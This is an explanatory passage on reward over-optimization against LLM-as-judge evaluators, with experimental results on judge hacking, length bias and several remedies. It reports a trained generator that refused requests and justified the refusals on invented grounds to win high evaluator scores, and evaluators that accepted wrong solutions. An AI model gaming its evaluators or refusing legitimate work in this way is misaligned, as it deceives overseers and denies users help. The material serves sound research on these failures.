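*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as its gold standard. Liu and colleagues used its scores to train evaluators built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, some of which wrote out their reasoning before scoring. They then trained generators against these evaluators with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

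Training against evaluators without reasoning repeated the 2022 pattern, in which the evaluator's scores rose while the gold standard's fell. With reasoning evaluators, both scores rose. A generator trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning evaluator got far higher gold scores than one trained against a 14-billion-parameter evaluator without reasoning. The two kinds of evaluator had agreed with the gold standard to a similar degree on a fixed test set, so the test did not predict this difference.

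But the high gold scores were misleading. The generator had learned to refuse requests and to argue, on invented grounds, that refusing was correct. gpt-oss-120b rated these responses highly, and so did OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the evaluator for the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. In creative writing, the generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. This happened even though Liu and colleagues had added a rule against such manipulation to the evaluator's prompt after seeing it in early runs. A larger model may share the training evaluator's errors, in which case it is not an independent standard.

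In mathematics, a program can check the answer, which provides a firmer standard. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. The evaluator is given a problem and one solution, but not the correct answer, and predicts the probability that the solution's final answer is correct. Although this is not a preference probability, the experiment is a good test of how long calibration lasts, because Wang calibrated the probability on the starting generators' outputs before using it as the reward.

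The table shows results for the generator with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of the test problems before training. The second column gives the chance, before training, that the evaluator rates a correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Evaluator | Correct rated higher, % | Solutions accepted, before and after, % | Problems solved after 150 steps, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5 | 47 → 58 | 33 |
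| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.4 | 57 → 91 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2 | 60 → 88 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82.9 | 59 → 94 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.2 | 60 → 91 | 11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 75.9 | 62 → 100 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.0 | 68 → 100 | 9 |

After training, every evaluator accepted more solutions, but the generator never solved more problems and usually solved fewer. Some of the accepted errors were ordinary. Even the strongest evaluator accepted a solution in which a larger generator worked correctly through a problem about pictures until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

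Evaluators that were initially better at telling right responses from wrong ones tended to be harder to exploit (correlation −0.69 across 12 pairings of generator and evaluator, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The initial test is therefore somewhat informative, but evaluators of similar size and initial accuracy still differed widely in how exploitable they were. Wang also tested the idea that an evaluator fails sooner when its lead over the generator is smaller. In one planned comparison, the evaluator with the larger lead failed 3.5 times sooner, but 12 pairings are too few to rule the idea out.

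A control run replaced the evaluator with a program that rewarded correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter generator then improved by 5.4 percentage points, so the evaluator's errors do seem to have held back its learning. The smaller generator made no detectable gain even with the program's reward, so its failure to improve under the evaluators is weak evidence that they were at fault. Its fall to 2% or 9% does seem to be due to the evaluators, though, because it still solved 32% with the program's reward.

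An optimizer can find an evaluator's weaknesses without any hint about where they are. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that discovered an evaluator's sensitivity to keywords, although nothing in the record of earlier changes pointed to it. Copying the right vocabulary raised the score more easily than being precise did.

### Losing ground on other benchmarks

Repeated training on preference pairs can also damage abilities that the evaluator doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues compared SPPO, DPO and IPO over three rounds of training, with PairRM supplying the training labels. The table shows PairRM's judgments of the trained generators alongside their scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, an average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and on GSM8K, one of the six. The entries for rounds 1, 2 and 3 are percentages.

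| Method | PairRM win rate against the starting model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 65.7 | 41.9 |
| DPO | 63.3, 67.0, 75.0 | 65.6, 65.4, 64.5 | 40.3, 40.0, 32.3 |
| IPO | 61.3, 70.7, 80.9 | 66.5, 64.7, 64.7 | 43.8, 39.2, 37.5 |
| SPPO | 65.1, 72.2, 78.1 | 66.7, 66.8, 66.4 | 43.8, 44.4, 42.7 |

PairRM's scores improved for every method in every round, but DPO lost nearly 10 percentage points on GSM8K, and IPO ended below the starting model after a good first round. SPPO did better, although its average also fell slightly in the third round.

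Over-optimization may not explain all of these declines. A generator can get worse at arithmetic because the training prompts rarely involve it, even if the evaluator rates every response correctly. Wu and colleagues suggest an "alignment tax", a general loss of ability from training on preferences. They also chose each method's settings by its win rate according to PairRM, which adds another round of selection by the same evaluator.

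"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" argues that its method, SPPO, did not over-optimize against PairRM, because letting PairRM choose among 16 responses from the final generator still raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.5% to 32.1%. This shows that PairRM could still rank the generator's responses usefully. However, an outside model trained with three rounds of DPO against PairRM improved similarly, from 26.4% to 30.0%, so the gain is not unique to SPPO.

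### Length and the evaluator's own style

Length bias is the best-measured of the systematic errors. Between the first and second rounds of IPO in the same experiments, the average response grew from 1,693 to 2,660 characters. The generator's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 20.8% to 23.4%, but its length-corrected win rate fell by 2.7 percentage points. GPT-4-Turbo was the evaluator in both cases.

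In *SeRA*, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) looked for the same bias in the implicit scores of a small model trained with DPO. The scores followed GPT-4's ratings closely but also followed response length. Training only on the pairs with the widest gaps in the model's own implicit scores weakened the link with length and kept the link with GPT-4's ratings. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's ratings did not weaken the link with length, perhaps because GPT-4 shares the bias.

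Removing the effect of length doesn't stop over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. They also found that length accounted for more of the implicit score in smaller models and under tighter limits on divergence. Length may be the easiest feature to learn, with subtler ones learned later.

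An evaluator may also overrate text written in its own style, and correcting for length doesn't remove this error. Comparing the evaluator's preferences with people's on the same pairs can measure it. Suppose people prefer responses from the evaluator's model family 50% of the time, and the evaluator prefers them 58% of the time. If the evaluator and people agree on responses of the same length from unrelated models, the difference of 8 percentage points is own-style bias. Kargi and Salinas noted that calibration doesn't remove this kind of bias. Liu and colleagues built their training evaluators from Qwen3, so they avoided using a Qwen3 model as their gold standard, but this precaution doesn't measure the bias. It is much less clear how far generators learn to imitate their evaluator's style during training than how far they learn to write longer responses.

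### What a pairwise probability changes

A single score has no upper limit, so exaggerating an overrated feature can keep raising it, whereas a preference probability can't exceed 1. Suppose an evaluator adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds for every 100 tokens it has beyond its opponent's length. Against an equally good opponent that always writes 200 tokens, a 300-token response wins with probability 0.62, a 500-token response with 0.82, and a 1,000-token response with 0.98. Extending the response to 1,500 tokens adds less than 0.02, so a modest KL penalty is enough to stop responses from getting longer.

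That protection depends on a fixed opponent. In self-play, the opponent soon writes 1,000 tokens too, and a response of 1,100 tokens again wins with probability 0.62, so the incentive to add another 100 tokens is as strong as it was at the start. GRPO also weakens the protection by dividing by the standard deviation.

An evaluator with a length bias still has it when it reads both responses together, and it favors the longer response in every comparison, whatever the order. When Liu and colleagues replaced their scoring evaluators with pairwise ones, they again found that reasoning evaluators led to higher gold scores. The resulting Llama model outperformed several leading models on both the difficult prompts and the creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard-V2.

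### A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop

The simplest remedy is to keep the generator close to the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence. Like early stopping, it only made the score level off sooner, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it didn't improve their results. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a method that adjusts the penalty reaches a better peak than the standard DPO loss, so how one applies the constraint may matter more than its overall strength.

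No single limit on divergence suits every evaluator. In Wang's experiments, an evaluator with 3 billion parameters accepted many more wrong solutions once the smaller generator's divergence reached 5 to 7 nats (units based on natural logarithms). With the 7-billion-parameter evaluator and the larger generator, this happened at 13 to 16 nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the limit should grow with the number of comparisons behind the evaluator. A limit that is too strict makes the generator miss improvements that the evaluator judged correctly.

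Stopping early requires an independent signal at each checkpoint, and developers can misread that signal. Wang's generators got more answers right in the responses sampled during training, but in the four pairings that Wang checked, most of this gain came from the generator sampling its most likely answers more often. Those answers had hardly improved, so the gain overstated how much the generator had learned. Picking the checkpoint with the best score is also a form of best-of-n, which favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. With 200 test problems, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints would appear about 6 points better than it is.

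### Several evaluators and a pessimistic score

If evaluators make different mistakes, combining them makes each mistake harder to exploit. In the best-of-16 example, averaging four evaluators with independent errors lowers the winner's average error from 1.25 to 0.39 and raises its quality from 1.25 to 1.58. Taking the lowest of the four scores is more cautious, because a response then scores too high only if all four evaluators overrate it. However, a good but unusual response gets a low score if even one evaluator underrates it.

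Evaluators trained on the same comparisons tend to share blind spots, and taking the average or minimum of their predictions doesn't fix those. Using different model families should help, but the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment succeeded with a Qwen3 evaluator, with gpt-oss-120b and with GPT-4.1. These three were not fully independent, though, because the Qwen3 evaluator had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The risk measures of Horwitz and colleagues are also pessimistic, but only about which opponent or annotator a response will face, so they don't address errors that the evaluator makes regardless of the opponent.

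The other drawback is the compute required. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to run one reasoning evaluator, as many as they used to train the generator, and each additional evaluator of that size would need about 32 more.

### New comparisons and adversarial training

Developers can also collect comparisons of the current generator's responses and retrain the evaluator on them, as Christiano and colleagues did with simulated robots. The new labels then cover the kinds of responses the evaluator misjudges. In the earlier example, a feature found in 1% of responses appears in only one of the two responses in about 20 of 1,000 random pairs. Once the generator uses it in half its responses, that number rises to about 500. The labels then give plenty of evidence that the feature is worthless, as long as they come from a source that doesn't overrate it too.

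Gao and colleagues kept each evaluator fixed while they optimized against it, so their curves don't show how much updating it would help. Good labels are also expensive. Ko and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's labels for Direct Nash Optimization at $34,000. Their method avoids this expense by labelling new responses with the generator's implicit score, but a generator that labels its own responses can repeat its mistakes. A small set of trusted labels isn't enough either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an evaluator tuned on ten cases came to fit those ten rather than human judgment in general.

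*Adversarial preference optimization*, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, alternates between training the evaluator and training the generator. The evaluator learns to rank a prepared high-quality response above the generator's latest one, then the generator trains against the updated evaluator. No one has to label the new responses. Ko and colleagues object that this assumes the prepared response is always better. If the generator's response is better on some prompts, the evaluator learns to rank the better answer lower. The evaluator may also learn to recognize who wrote a response instead of judging how good it is. Developers also have to train two models, each of which changes the other's task.

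### Doubly robust preference optimization

The last remedy uses recorded choices to correct the evaluator's errors during training. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the problem of estimating a generator's win rate against the policy that wrote the responses in the comparison data. There are two simple ways to do it. One can have the evaluator compare the generator's responses with those in the data, which works if the evaluator's probabilities are right. Or one can reuse the recorded choices and give each response the weight

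w(y) = π(y | x)/π̂_ref(y | x),

where π̂_ref is an estimate of the policy that wrote the data. This works if that estimate is right.

Their method starts with the evaluator's answer and adds a correction, the average over recorded pairs of

½ · [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · (z − p̂),

where z is 1 if y₁ won and 0 if it lost, and p̂ is the probability the evaluator gave to y₁ winning. The correction is therefore a weighted average of the evaluator's errors on the data.

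In the running example, suppose the data come from a policy that writes A, B and C equally often, and the new generator always writes A. The generator's true win rate is 0.633. If the evaluator is uninformative and always outputs 0.5, the correct weight of 3 for A gives a correction of 0.133, which brings the total to 0.633. If the evaluator is right but the estimated policy writes A half the time, A's weight is wrongly 2. The evaluator's errors average zero, so the correction does too, and the total is again 0.633. If both the evaluator and the weight are wrong in these ways, the total is 0.589.

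Either the preference model has to give the true preference probability for each pair, which takes more than good accuracy, or the reference policy has to give the true probabilities with which the source of the data wrote its responses. If neither is exactly right, the leading error is proportional to the product of their errors, which is small when both are small. Training then maximizes the estimated win rate minus a KL penalty.

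The guarantee also requires the weights to stay below a fixed limit, and over-optimization can violate this condition. If a generator makes each of a response's 200 tokens 5% more likely, the response's weight is about 17,000. Xu and colleagues cap large weights to keep training stable, but this removes part of the correction. Responses absent from the data get no correction. The method also treats the recorded choices as correct, so if annotators favoured long responses, it will preserve that bias.

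In a simulation with film reviews, the estimated win rate was close to the true value of 0.681 when either input was right and stayed far from it when both were wrong. For generators trained on Reddit summaries, GPT-4o preferred the method's outputs to those of seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. The 98.5% result, against IPO, is so high that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. On dialogue, with a Bradley–Terry evaluator, the method beat PPO in 57% of comparisons and did about as well as DPO. It takes more computation than DPO because it needs a preference model, an estimate of the reference policy and new samples from the generator during training. These comparisons are between finished generators, so they don't show whether the method would maintain quality for longer as training continues.
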